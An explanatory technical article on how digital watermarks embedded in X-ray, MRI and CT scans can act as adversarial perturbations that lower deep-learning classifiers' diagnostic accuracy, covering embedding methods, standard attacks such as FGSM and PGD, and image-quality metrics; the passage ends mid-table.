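# Digital watermarking as an adversarial attack on deep-learning medical image classifiers

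## Watermarks in medical images and adversarial perturbations

A digital watermark is a message hidden in an image through small changes to its pixels, which software can read back. In medicine, the message may be a patient's details or a code for detecting whether anyone has altered the scan. An adversarial perturbation is also a small change to an image's pixels, but it is meant to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For years, work on watermarking in information security had little connection to work on adversarial perturbations in machine learning.

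Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, studied watermarks as adversarial perturbations. They embedded watermarks in chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and lung CT scans, then tested the marked images on neural networks trained to diagnose disease. They reported that accuracy fell by over 50% according to their abstract, or by up to 41% according to their conclusion. They called this a new category of attack, "watermarking attacks", and warned that a technique meant to protect patients could act as a trojan inside diagnostic software.

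The claim was surprising because misleading a neural network with a faint change usually takes deliberate calculation, and a watermark's designer normally has no classifier in mind. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that random noise of the same size as an adversarial change will in many cases have essentially no effect, and a watermark would seem more like that noise than like an attack. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) had already warned of a different danger in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*. They feared that a network trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked scans might learn to detect the watermark instead of the disease. The 2022 experiments tested networks that had already been trained.

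### How a classifier reads a scan

A computer stores a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 50,176 brightness values. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one score for each possible diagnosis. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) write this function as f, and f_k(x) is the score that image x receives for class k out of K classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The X-rays in the 2022 study had three classes (K = 3): normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. If a scan scores 0.48 for pneumonia, 0.45 for normal and 0.07 for COVID-19, the answer is pneumonia. Moving 0.02 from the pneumonia score to the normal score changes the answer to normal.

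Most medical classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Small filters slide across the image, each multiplying a patch of pixels by a set of weights and adding up the products. Further layers filter the results, so early layers respond to simple shapes and later ones to more complex features. *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021) traces the method in radiology to 1995, when Lo and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers to look for lung nodules on X-rays. A much later network, CheXNet, sorts chest X-rays into 14 diseases. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square patches and weigh every patch against every other.

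Training sets a model's weights θ by adjusting them to reduce a loss function J(θ, x, y) over many labelled images. The loss measures how badly the model does on an image x whose correct label is y. Labelled scans are scarce, so developers often adapt a network already trained on everyday photographs, as Apostolidis and Papakostas did with the three networks in their 2022 experiments.

Accuracy is the share of test images, kept out of training, that the classifier labels correctly. A fall from 90% to 45% is a loss of 45 percentage points and also a loss of 50%, and authors do not always make clear which they mean. The baseline for comparison also varies, because guessing gets half the answers right when there are two equally common classes and a quarter when there are four. If 90 patients in 100 are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" every time is 90% accurate but finds no disease.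 *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), based on a structured survey of experts, lists such class imbalance among 37 sources of error in judging these systems. Some studies therefore report the area under the ROC curve, which for a two-class task is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher for disease than a randomly chosen healthy one.

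### What medical watermarks are for

Eichelberg and colleagues name three purposes for watermarks in medical images. A watermark can authenticate a scan by recording where it came from, and verify its integrity by revealing whether anyone has changed it. It can also carry data. Some teleradiology systems remove the patient's name from the file, hide it in the pixels, and send the image without encryption.

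Authentication and tamper detection call for different watermarks. A robust watermark suits authentication because it remains readable after ordinary processing such as lossy compression. A fragile watermark reveals tampering because it breaks when anyone modifies the image. *Deep Learning for Image Watermarking* (Bistroń, Żurada and Piotrowski, 2026) places semi-fragile watermarks between the two, since they survive routine processing but not heavier or deliberate changes.

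Digital signatures can serve some of the same purposes without changing any pixels. A signature is a cryptographic code stored beside the image data, but Eichelberg and colleagues explain that a forger can delete it. If only some images in an archive have signatures, nobody may notice. A watermark is harder to remove, but it degrades the image, which is usually unacceptable for a medical scan. Many designers therefore keep the watermark out of the region of interest, the part that matters for diagnosis, although software cannot find that region automatically in every type of image. Medical watermarking also has no common standard.

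Some schemes avoid lasting damage to the image. With a reversible watermark, the software can remove the mark and restore the original pixels exactly. One design described in *Image-Compression Techniques* marks the region of interest and stores the bits it overwrites elsewhere in the same image. A zero-watermark changes no pixels. The software derives a code from features of the image and stores it separately. *A SURF and SVD-based robust zero-watermarking for medical image integrity* presents this as a way to preserve the original quality. A zero-watermark cannot disturb a classifier, because the classifier still receives the original image.

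Any watermark that changes pixels involves a trade-off between payload (L, the number of message bits), robustness and invisibility. Bistroń and colleagues stress that improving one tends to worsen the others. A longer message requires altering more values. A more robust mark requires changing each value by a larger amount, called the embedding strength, so that compression cannot erase the difference. The most robust marks therefore also alter the scan the most, which makes them the most likely to disrupt a classifier.

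### Adversarial perturbations

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Theorists are still studying this weakness, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

In symbols, an attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly as y, and looks for a perturbation δ such that x + δ is still a valid image, the highest-scoring class of x + δ is no longer y, and δ is small. The usual test of smallness is a limit ε on the change to any single pixel:

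|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 lets a pixel change by about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit greyscale image, and ε = 0.15 by about 38. Apostolidis and Papakostas tested conventional attacks across this range to compare them with their watermarks. They judged the changes invisible at 0.01, slight at 0.07 for most methods, and perceptible at 0.15.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular wrong answer, such as labeling a pneumonia X-ray "normal".

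Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. Black-box attackers do not have the parameters, but their access varies. Some can submit images and read every class score, some see only the final answer, and others cannot query the model at all. Apostolidis and Papakostas use a separate term, "grey-box", for attacks in which the attacker knows the model's structure but not its parameters. Finding the most damaging place for a watermark requires feedback from the classifier or one much like it, even if the embedding software itself does not use a classifier.

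An attacker without access to the target model can still make the perturbation on a substitute model and use it against the target, which is called a transfer attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that adversarial examples often worked on other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training images. Perturbations can be less effective on a model other than the one used to make them. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed with its own gradients, but 40.9% of images perturbed with those of a second network, which they had trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

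### FGSM, PGD and Square Attack

Three standard methods recur in the medical studies. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, it shows whether brightening or darkening raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step. In a well-known demonstration that changed a network's classification of a photograph, ε was 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version, in which the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label falls.

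Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with s for the size of a step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the loss rose quickly, levelled off, and ended at similar values each time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better.

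Both formulas need the gradient, so they are white-box methods unless the attacker relies on transfer. Apostolidis and Papakostas relied on transfer, making their FGSM and PGD images on different networks from the ones under attack. They therefore compared the watermark with weakened versions of the two methods, and an attacker with full access could probably do more harm with either.

Square Attack needs only the class scores, not the gradient. It first covers the image with thin vertical stripes, each brighter or darker than the original by ε, the largest change allowed. Then it repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts the pixels there up or down to that limit, and gets new scores from the classifier. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, until the classifier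 mislabels the image or the queries run out. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best comparable method.

### Measuring how faint a change is

Watermark and attack studies alike have to show that their changes are hard to see, and most report one or both of two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, is

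PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

in decibels. MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an 8-bit image. MSE is the mean squared error: subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. Higher PSNR means a fainter change. Shifting every pixel by one grey level gives an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of 48.1 dB, while shifting every pixel by ten levels gives 28.1 dB. But shifting one pixel in a hundred by ten levels also gives an MSE of 1, and so 48.1 dB again. PSNR cannot tell a faint haze over the whole scan from a much stronger disturbance in one corner. It also depends on how the software scales brightness, as *M3-Score* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generated radiology images, points out.

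The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes closer to what the eye compares. It measures how well two images agree in average brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark within small windows. Identical images score 100%. The score for a whole image is usually the mean of the local scores, as in *Image quality assessment for determining efficacy and limitations* (2019), and averaging can hide local damage. For example, suppose a chest X-ray fills 100 windows of equal size, and a watermark reduces the score to 20% in the five windows over a suspicious spot in the lung. If the other 95 are untouched, the mean is (95 × 100 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 96%, even though the damage covers the part of the scan that decides the diagnosis.

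This is a recognised problem in medical imaging. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of retinal photograph research, warns that SSIM may not be sensitive enough to local changes that could be crucial medical details. In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025) note that both scores work well for many natural images but that researchers have reported discrepancies in medical ones.

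In the 2022 X-ray results, SSIM fell as the watermark's payload and embedding strength increased. With 100 message bits at the lowest strength, SSIM was 99.4%. Raising the payload tenfold lowered it to 97.6%, raising the strength sixfold lowered it to 97.5%, and doing both lowered it to 79.0%. Apostolidis and Papakostas then compared their watermark with PGD. At ε = 0.15, PGD cut accuracy to 79.8% with an SSIM of 44.3%, while the watermark cut accuracy to about 82% with an SSIM of about 80%. They considered the higher SSIM an advantage of the watermark, and explained that it arose because the watermark occupies one patch, whereas the other attacks spread noise over the whole image. Because SSIM is averaged over the whole image, a high value is weak evidence that a radiologist would overlook the patch.

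### Ordinary, searched and computed watermarks

Much of the apparent disagreement about watermarks and classifiers comes from putting three different things under one name.

An ordinary watermark is embedded for security or ownership, without regard to any classifier. Zedan, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) tested such watermarks in *Nested Attention Network for Robust Medical Image Segmentation Under Digital Watermarking*. They used established techniques to hide a small logo in scans, and trained their models only on clean images so that any drop in performance must come from the watermark. In their earlier work on classification, accuracy had fallen by at most 0.15%.

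A searched watermark is an ordinary watermark whose position or settings the experimenter chose because they harmed a classifier's performance most. Apostolidis and Papakostas used searched watermarks in their 2022 attack. They tried 81 positions, combining nine horizontal and nine vertical settings, and reported the result for the most effective position at each payload and strength. This is a legitimate way to study an attack, since a real attacker would also pick the worst spot. But a hospital can't use these results to predict the effect of a mark placed without reference to a classifier, because the other 80 positions did no more harm than the one reported. *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks* (2020) had already applied a related idea to natural images, embedding one picture in another with chosen parameters, and reported a success rate of 95.47%.

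In a computed watermark, an algorithm optimises the mark's pattern or placement to mislead a classifier. *Preventing Unauthorized AI Over-Analysis by Medical Image Adversarial Watermarking* (2023) does this with a visible logo to protect images from unauthorised analysis. The logo is meant to make unauthorised diagnostic software fail, while authorised users can remove it and recover an image that the software classifies correctly. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) depart further from the usual meaning of "watermark". Their "adversarial watermark" is ordinary PGD noise added to photographs of skin disease, and it contains no recoverable message.

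Searched and computed marks differ partly in degree, since trying 81 positions is itself a crude optimisation. Ordinary marks are more clearly distinct from the other two kinds, but researchers have moved between them without saying so, using "watermarking attack" and close variants for all three. Apostolidis and Papakostas based a warning about the everyday use of security watermarks on an experiment with searched marks. Zedan and colleagues list the 2022 paper among findings that conflict with their own, although the two teams measured different things. The kind of mark used matters for every result discussed below.

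Watermarking and machine-learning researchers also use "attack" and "robust" differently. In the watermarking literature, an "attack" usually means an attempt to erase or distort the mark, and a "robust" mark is one that survives it. In machine learning, a robust classifier is one that keeps its accuracy on perturbed images. Attacks that remove watermarks are a different subject from attacks that use watermarks to mislead a classifier. Watermarks that developers place in a neural network's weights to identify its owner are also a different subject, because they don't change the patient's scan.

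## How embedding a watermark changes the pixels

Any watermarked image equals the original plus a second image that holds only the changes. The embedding method determines how large the changes are, where in the scan they fall and how fine their texture is, and each of these can affect a classifier's output for the watermarked image.

Some watermarking methods change pixel values directly. Others express the image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, change some of the weights (called coefficients), and convert the result back into pixels. Raising one coefficient adds a faint copy of its pattern to the scan.

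### Least-significant-bit replacement

Least-significant-bit (LSB) replacement overwrites the last binary digit of a pixel's grey level with one bit of the message, which changes the grey level by at most one. For example, a grey level of 150 is 10010110 in binary, so storing a 1 raises it to 151 and storing a 0 leaves it unchanged. To read the message, software needs only the marked image and the positions of the pixels that carry the message.

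If the message looks random, about half of the pixels already end in the right bit, so the mean squared change over the marked pixels is 1/2. The damage is therefore limited, and even a message that fills every pixel leaves the scan with a PSNR of 51.1 dB.

Zedan and colleagues hid a 64 by 64 black-and-white logo, or 4,096 bits. Their software finds strong edges by measuring how steeply brightness changes across the scan, then writes the bits into pixels along those edges. The marked scans had a PSNR of 60 to 62 dB, the score an image would get if between one pixel in 15 and one in 24 had changed by one grey level.

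Bistroń and colleagues describe LSB methods as simple and high in capacity but easy to destroy. Some variants use the third or fourth binary digit from the end instead of the last, which changes a pixel by four or eight grey levels and disturbs the scan far more than the basic method does.

### Additive embedding in wavelet coefficients

The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) separates coarse content from fine detail. Its simplest form, the Haar transform, processes the image in blocks of two by two pixels. Suppose a block has 100 and 102 in its top row and 98 and 104 in its bottom row. The coarse coefficient is half the sum of the four pixels, 202. The three detail coefficients are half the differences between left and right (−4), top and bottom (0), and the two diagonals (2). Collecting each kind of coefficient from all blocks gives four half-sized images, called sub-bands. LL1 holds the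 coarse content, and LH1, HL1 and HH1 hold the detail, with the diagonal differences in HH1. Applying the same step to LL1 gives a second level, and so on.

Additive embedding changes a coefficient C by adding a scaled value of the watermark W:

C′ = C + α · W

Adding 2 to the diagonal coefficient in the example changes the block's top row to 101 and 101 and its bottom row to 97 and 105. Two pixels rise by one level, two fall by one, and the average stays the same. A watermark in the first-level detail is therefore a very fine checkerboard or stripe texture.

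The scheme that Zedan and colleagues tested shuffles the logo's dots until they resemble noise, then adds the result to LH1, HL1 and HH1 with α = 0.1. It adds a fourth copy to LL4, the coarse content at the fourth level, with α = 0.001. All four copies go into the blue channel of a colour image. A greyscale scan stored in colour has three equal channels, so changing only the blue one gives the scan a faint tint. If software later combines the channels using the usual brightness weights, blue counts for about 11% and the mark shrinks in proportion.

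The effect of the strength α depends on how the watermark W and the pixels are scaled. If W consists of zeros and ones and pixels run from 0 to 255, α = 0.1 moves a pixel by 0.05 of a grey level for each sub-band. If pixels also run from 0 to 1, the same α moves a pixel by nearly 13 grey levels for each sub-band. Zedan and colleagues report a PSNR of 47 to 49 dB, which rules out the first scaling because it would give a PSNR above 64 dB. Even with the second scaling, the copy in LL4 changes the image very little, because one LL4 coefficient covers 16 by 16 pixels and α = 0.001 moves each pixel by about 0.016 of a grey level.

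### Wavelets with singular value decomposition

A third scheme in the same study adds another layer. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The weights of these patterns are the singular values. The software converts the scan to grey, resizes it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, scrambles the logo, and takes the 512 by 512 table of diagonal detail, HH1. It then computes

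HH1 = U · S · Vᵀ

S + αW = U₁ · S₁ · V₁ᵀ

HH1′ = U · S₁ · Vᵀ

S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding the logo puts nonzero values off the diagonal, so the software decomposes the sum and returns only the new singular values, S₁, to the image. Much of the information about the logo is in U₁ and V₁, which anyone extracting the logo has to obtain separately.

Each SVD pattern can span the whole sub-band, so this mark has no single location. It slightly strengthens or weakens diagonal detail already in the scan. PSNR with this scheme was 50 to 51 dB.

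### Krawtchouk moments and the position of the mark

The 2022 attack used a different set of patterns. A moment measures how much of one pattern an image contains: the software multiplies the image by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. For an image of N by N pixels with brightness f(x, y) at column x and row y, the Krawtchouk moment of orders n and m is

Kₙₘ = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · K̄ₙ(x; p₁, N − 1) · K̄ₘ(y; p₂, N − 1)

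The orders set the number of ripples in the pattern. Low orders describe coarse shapes and high orders describe finer ones. Fouda (2026), in *Watermarking and Reconstructing Multi-channel Images in the Transform Domain*, used these moments to mark retinal photographs and defines the weighted polynomial K̄ as

K̄ₙ(x; p, M) = Kₙ(x; p, M) · √( w(x; p, M) / ρ(n; p, M) )

Here Kₙ is the ordinary Krawtchouk polynomial, and ρ is a scaling factor that makes the squares of K̄ₙ add up to 1. The weight w is the binomial distribution:

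w(x; p, M) = (M choose x) · pˣ · (1 − p)^(M − x)

This is the chance of getting x heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It peaks near x = pM and falls quickly on both sides, so each low-order pattern occupies one part of the image. In a scan 224 pixels wide, p₁ = 0.1 centres the pattern near column 22, 0.5 near column 112 and 0.9 near column 201. The second parameter, p₂, sets the pattern's vertical position in the same way.

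Watermark designers valued this control long before anyone used it against a classifier. In *Local watermarks based on Krawtchouk moments*, Yap and Paramesran (2004) pointed out that the user could choose which part of the image the watermark affects. In *Near optimum local image watermarking using Krawtchouk moments*, Papakostas, Tsougenis and Koulouriotis (2010) chose p₁ and p₂ with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies its best candidates. They wanted a better watermark, whereas the 2022 search looked for the greatest loss of accuracy.

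The mark's position can be adjusted, but its area depends on the length of the message. Each bit occupies one moment, so a longer message needs higher orders, whose patterns reach further from the centre. Apostolidis and Papakostas note that a longer message disturbs a larger part of the image. At p = 0.5, the main ripples of order n extend roughly √(n(M − n)) pixels to each side of the centre. If the moments fill a square of orders, 100 bits need orders 0 to 9 and 1,000 bits need orders up to about 31. In a scan 224 pixels wide, the first mark would span about 88 pixels and the second about 154. These marks would cover 15% and nearly half of the scan's area respectively, so the largest marks of 2022 were only loosely local.

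### Dither modulation

After computing L moments, the embedder changes each one to store a 0 or a 1. It uses dither modulation, a method from Chen and Wornell's *Quantization Index Modulation* (2001). The method has two grids of permitted values, one for each bit. Both grids have the same spacing, but the second is shifted by half a step, which puts it as far from the first as possible. To store a bit, the embedder rounds the moment to the nearest value on that bit's grid.

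The rule is hard to make out in the 2022 paper, where the division is unclear. An earlier article with one of the same authors prints it in full: Papakostas, Tsougenis and Koulouriotis (2016), in *Fuzzy knowledge-based adaptive image watermarking by the method of moments*, give it as

K′ = round((K − d) / Δ) · Δ + d

K is the original moment, K′ is the new one, and Δ, the embedding strength, is the step between permitted values. The offset d depends on the bit, with d(1) = d(0) + Δ/2. The offset d(0) is a random number between 0 and Δ, drawn separately for each moment.

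For example, if the moment K is 437, the step Δ is 100 and d(0) = 20, then d(1) = 70. For bit 0, (437 − 20)/100 is 4.17, which rounds to 4, so the new moment is 4 × 100 + 20 = 420, a decrease of 17. For bit 1, (437 − 70)/100 is 3.67, which also rounds to 4, so the new moment is 4 × 100 + 70 = 470, an increase of 33. The moment never changes by more than half a step, which is 50 here.

The reader computes the same moment from the image it receives and checks which grid is closer. If compression has shifted the moment from 420 to 441, the nearest value for bit 0 is 21 away and the nearest for bit 1 is 29 away, so the reader still gets a 0. An error requires a shift of more than Δ/4. This tolerance and the size of the disturbance both grow in proportion to Δ.

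Unlike simple addition, this method does not require the reader to have the original image or to pick out a weak signal from the much stronger picture around it. Chen and Wornell also showed that it outperforms low-bit replacement, with a squared distance between the two grids that is 75% (2.43 dB) larger for the same average distortion.

Papakostas and colleagues then add the changes to the image. If Dᵢ = Kᵢ′ − Kᵢ is the change in the i-th moment and Pᵢ is its two-dimensional pattern, the marked image g is

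g(x, y) = f(x, y) + Σᵢ Dᵢ · Pᵢ(x, y)

The software adds L scaled patterns to the original pixels, so it never has to rebuild the whole scan from its moments. The added patterns appear as a patch of overlapping ripples.

### The total change in the pixels

These rules allow an estimate of how strong the mark is before anyone embeds it. The rounding error D is about equally likely to take any value between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, because the offset is random. The mean square of such an error is

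(1/Δ) ∫ e² de, from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, = Δ²/12

The patterns are orthonormal. Multiplying two different patterns together and summing over the image gives 0, and doing the same with a pattern and itself gives 1. When the changes in the image are squared and summed, all the cross terms vanish, leaving only the squares of the Dᵢ. The expected total is therefore

Σ (pixel change)² ≈ L · Δ² / 12

Dividing the total squared change by the number of pixels gives the mean squared error, which determines the PSNR. Apostolidis and Papakostas do not give the size of their images at embedding, so the figures here assume 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for their networks, and brightness from 0 to 255. Their weakest setting, L = 100 and Δ = 50, gives a total squared change of about 20,800, a mean of 0.42 per pixel and a PSNR of 52 dB. Their strongest, L = 1,000 and Δ = 300, gives a total of 7.5 million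 (360 times as much), a mean of about 150 and a PSNR of 26 dB. At 512 by 512 pixels, the same total change would be spread over more pixels, and each PSNR would be about 7 dB higher.

In the 2016 experiments, Papakostas and colleagues adjusted Δ until marks on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels had a PSNR close to 40 dB. On one photograph, Δ was 117.5 for 100 bits, 65 for 300 bits and 50 for 500 bits. The product LΔ² is therefore nearly constant, between 1.25 and 1.38 million, as the formula predicts. However, the formula also predicts a PSNR of about 46 dB for these values, so the measured marks had roughly four times the expected squared change. Moving every coefficient twice as far would produce this gap, but nothing in the published rule explains why that would happen. If the 2022 software behaved the same way, the PSNR of its marks ranged from about 46 to 20 dB instead of 52 to 26.

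Values of the step Δ also cannot be compared across different kinds of moment. For 100 bits, a step of 4 produced 40 dB with Tchebichef moments, another family tested in 2016, while Krawtchouk moments reached 40 dB with a step of 117.5.

PSNR puts marks of every kind on one scale with FGSM perturbations, whose PSNR follows directly from ε.

| PSNR | Mean squared change | A change of this size |
|---|---|---|
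| 67 dB | 0.013 | About one pixel in eighty moves by one grey level |
| 61 dB | 0.05 | About one pixel in twenty moves by one grey level |
| 52 dB | 0.42 | Krawtchouk mark, L = 100, Δ = 50 (estimate) |
| 48 dB | 1 | Every pixel moves by one grey level |
| 40 dB | 6.5 | FGSM with ε = 0.01 |
| 26 dB | 150 | Krawtchouk mark, L = 1,000, Δ = 300 (estimate) |

On average, the weakest Krawtchouk mark thus changes pixels much less than the weakest FGSM attack in the 2022 comparison, and the strongest mark changes them far more than that attack. The changes inside the patch are larger than these averages. For the strongest mark, a typical pixel there would change by about 18 grey levels if the patch is in the centre. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the ripples are concentrated in the upper left corner, and the same total change works out at nearly 30 grey levels per pixel.

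### Learned watermarks

Newer systems use neural networks to choose the pattern. One network, the embedder or encoder, receives an image and a message and produces the changes. A second, the extractor or decoder, learns to read the message. During training, the software crops, compresses or otherwise edits the marked images before the extractor receives them, and adjusts both networks until the extractor can recover the message. Bistroń and colleagues trace the designs from convolutional networks to versions with a discriminator, a third network trained to distinguish marked images from clean ones, which leads the embedder to produce fainter marks. More recent designs use transformers, which can help select where to place the mark, and diffusion models.

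*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that hides 256 bits in this way. In simplified form, the marked image is again the original plus α times the embedder's output. The system shrinks the image to 256 by 256 pixels, computes the mark at that size, and enlarges the mark to fit the original. It then weakens the mark more in smooth areas, where people would notice it, than along edges.

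On 1,280 by 1,280 images, Pixel Seal had an average PSNR of 48.9 dB, and eight other learned models ranged from 41.4 to 53.7 dB. Video Seal 0.0 scored highest, even though it left small but plainly visible blobs. These tests used everyday photographs and generated pictures, so they don't directly measure how such marks affect medical scans.

An algorithm optimises these patterns, but they are still ordinary watermarks in the sense used here because the algorithm is trained to keep the message readable and the watermark inconspicuous, not to mislead a diagnostic classifier.

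### Rounding, resizing and compression

A watermarked image goes through several processing steps before it reaches a classifier. PSNR usually measures the change to the pixels right after embedding, and the change that reaches the classifier can be much smaller.

Saving a watermarked image as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel to a whole number. LSB replacement already produces whole numbers, so the mark stays intact if the file is saved without lossy compression. Wavelet and moment methods produce fractions, and where the mark moves a pixel by less than half a grey level, rounding restores the original value exactly. The LL4 copy in the additive wavelet scheme would disappear this way if it were embedded alone. Rounding is unlikely to damage a Krawtchouk message, because independent rounding errors shift each moment by only about 0.3 on average, and the message can still be read after shifts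 of up to 12.5 even at Δ = 50.

Software also sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255. Scans often have a black background, where a watermark can't darken the pixels any further, so only its bright specks remain. Many CT scans are stored with 12 bits per pixel, and converting the full range to 8 bits discards the four lowest bits, along with any message hidden in the last bit.

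Shrinking an image weakens fine marks more than coarse ones. If software halves the width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, first-level Haar detail cancels completely, because its changes within every block add up to zero. The whole DWT-SVD mark and three of the four copies in the additive scheme lie in this detail. Resizing methods that select or weight the pixels differently preserve some of it. Averaging also weakens LSB changes. When every pixel carries a random bit, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the typical change from 0.7 to about 0.18 of a grey level. A scan of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has to shrink even more than this to fit a network that takes 224 by 224.

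Krawtchouk ripples are broader. Even at order 31, neighbouring peaks in a 224-pixel scan are roughly ten pixels apart, so shrinking the image by half preserves most of the pattern. Learned marks can survive resizing just as well. Pixel Seal's extractor works on an image reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, so the mark must remain readable at that size, which is close to the input size of many classifiers.

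Lossless compression does not change the pixels. JPEG, the most common lossy format, stores fine detail less precisely than coarse content, so it tends to destroy LSB messages and weaken first-level wavelet marks. Papakostas and colleagues measured its effect on Krawtchouk messages in the same photograph. At JPEG quality 40, the watermark reader recovered all of a 100-bit message with Δ = 117.5 and 99.4% of a 500-bit message with Δ = 50. At quality 10, it read 90% of the bits correctly in the shorter message and 56% in the longer one, compared with 50% for guessing. Pixel Seal's extractor read 98% to 99% of the bits correctly after compression.

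A message can become unreadable while much of the disturbance remains. In the 2016 tests, the smallest median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, corrupted 44% of the bits in the 100-bit message. A shift of just over Δ/4 in a moment is enough to corrupt a bit, and it need not bring the pixels closer to their original values. Heavy compression and filtering also alter the scan itself, so a fair test of the watermark's effect on a classifier must apply the same steps to the unmarked scan.

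## How a small pixel change alters a classifier's answer

A watermark that survives rounding, resizing and compression changes a diagnosis only if it moves the classifier's scores far enough. Whether it does depends on the mark's size and on how closely its pattern matches the changes the classifier is most sensitive to.

### The gradient and the margin

For a small change δ in the pixels, the score for class k moves by about

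f_k(x + δ) − f_k(x) ≈ g_k · δ

Here g_k is the gradient of the score. For each pixel, it gives how much the score rises when that pixel brightens by one grey level. The product g_k · δ multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and adds the results.

The classifier's answer depends on the gap between the top two scores. Let the margin M be the top class's lead over the runner-up, and let g be the runner-up's gradient minus the top class's gradient. (In the formula for embedding moments, g stood for the marked image. From here on it means this gradient.) The change closes the gap by g · δ, so the answer flips when

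g · δ > M

In the earlier X-ray example, pneumonia scored 0.48 and normal 0.45, so the gap M is 0.03. Changing one pixel by one grey level might narrow the gap by only a few millionths. But a scan has 50,176 pixels, and changing them all can close the gap if most of the changes narrow it. FGSM uses the sign of each pixel's gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken that pixel, so that the small effects add up.

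Watermark detection uses similar arithmetic. In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck treat a watermark detector as a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked, and note that attackers in both fields look for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. In a simple scheme, the detector multiplies each pixel by the corresponding value in the secret pattern and adds up the products. Its gradient is therefore the pattern itself, so embedding the pattern moves the detector's score more than any other change of the same size. A diagnostic classifier has a different gradient, which an ordinary watermark matches only by chance.

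### Aligned and random changes

Write ‖δ‖ for the length of a change, the square root of its total squared pixel change. Then

g · δ = ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. A perfectly aligned change has cos θ = 1. For a random change in d dimensions, the squares of its cosines with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore 1/√d. For a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 1/224, which means that a random change moves the scores less than half a percent as far as an aligned change of equal energy.

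Suppose ‖g‖ is 0.001 in the X-ray example. An aligned change needs a length of 0.03/0.001 = 30 to flip the answer, or about 0.13 of a grey level per pixel. A random change typically needs about 30 grey levels per pixel, which gives a PSNR of under 19 dB. Even at that size, half of all random patterns would shift the scores further towards the correct answer.

The factor of 224 equals 47 dB, so a low-bit watermark with a PSNR of 61 dB should disturb the scores about as much as an aligned change with a PSNR of 108 dB. That aligned change is fainter than changing one pixel in the whole scan by one grey level, which gives a PSNR of 95 dB.

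Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, to alter a classifier's answer, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest deliberately chosen change that does so, where d is the number of values in the input image. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries are flat enough. For the photograph classifiers they tested, √d was about 400, and random noise had to be clearly visible to change a cauliflower's label to "artichoke".

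Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on medical images in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*. They made adversarial perturbations on one network and used them against another. As a control, they moved the values in each perturbation to random pixels, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for their FGSM perturbations.

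| Images | Clean | FGSM at 40 dB | Shuffled, 40 dB | FGSM at 30.5 dB | Shuffled, 30.5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
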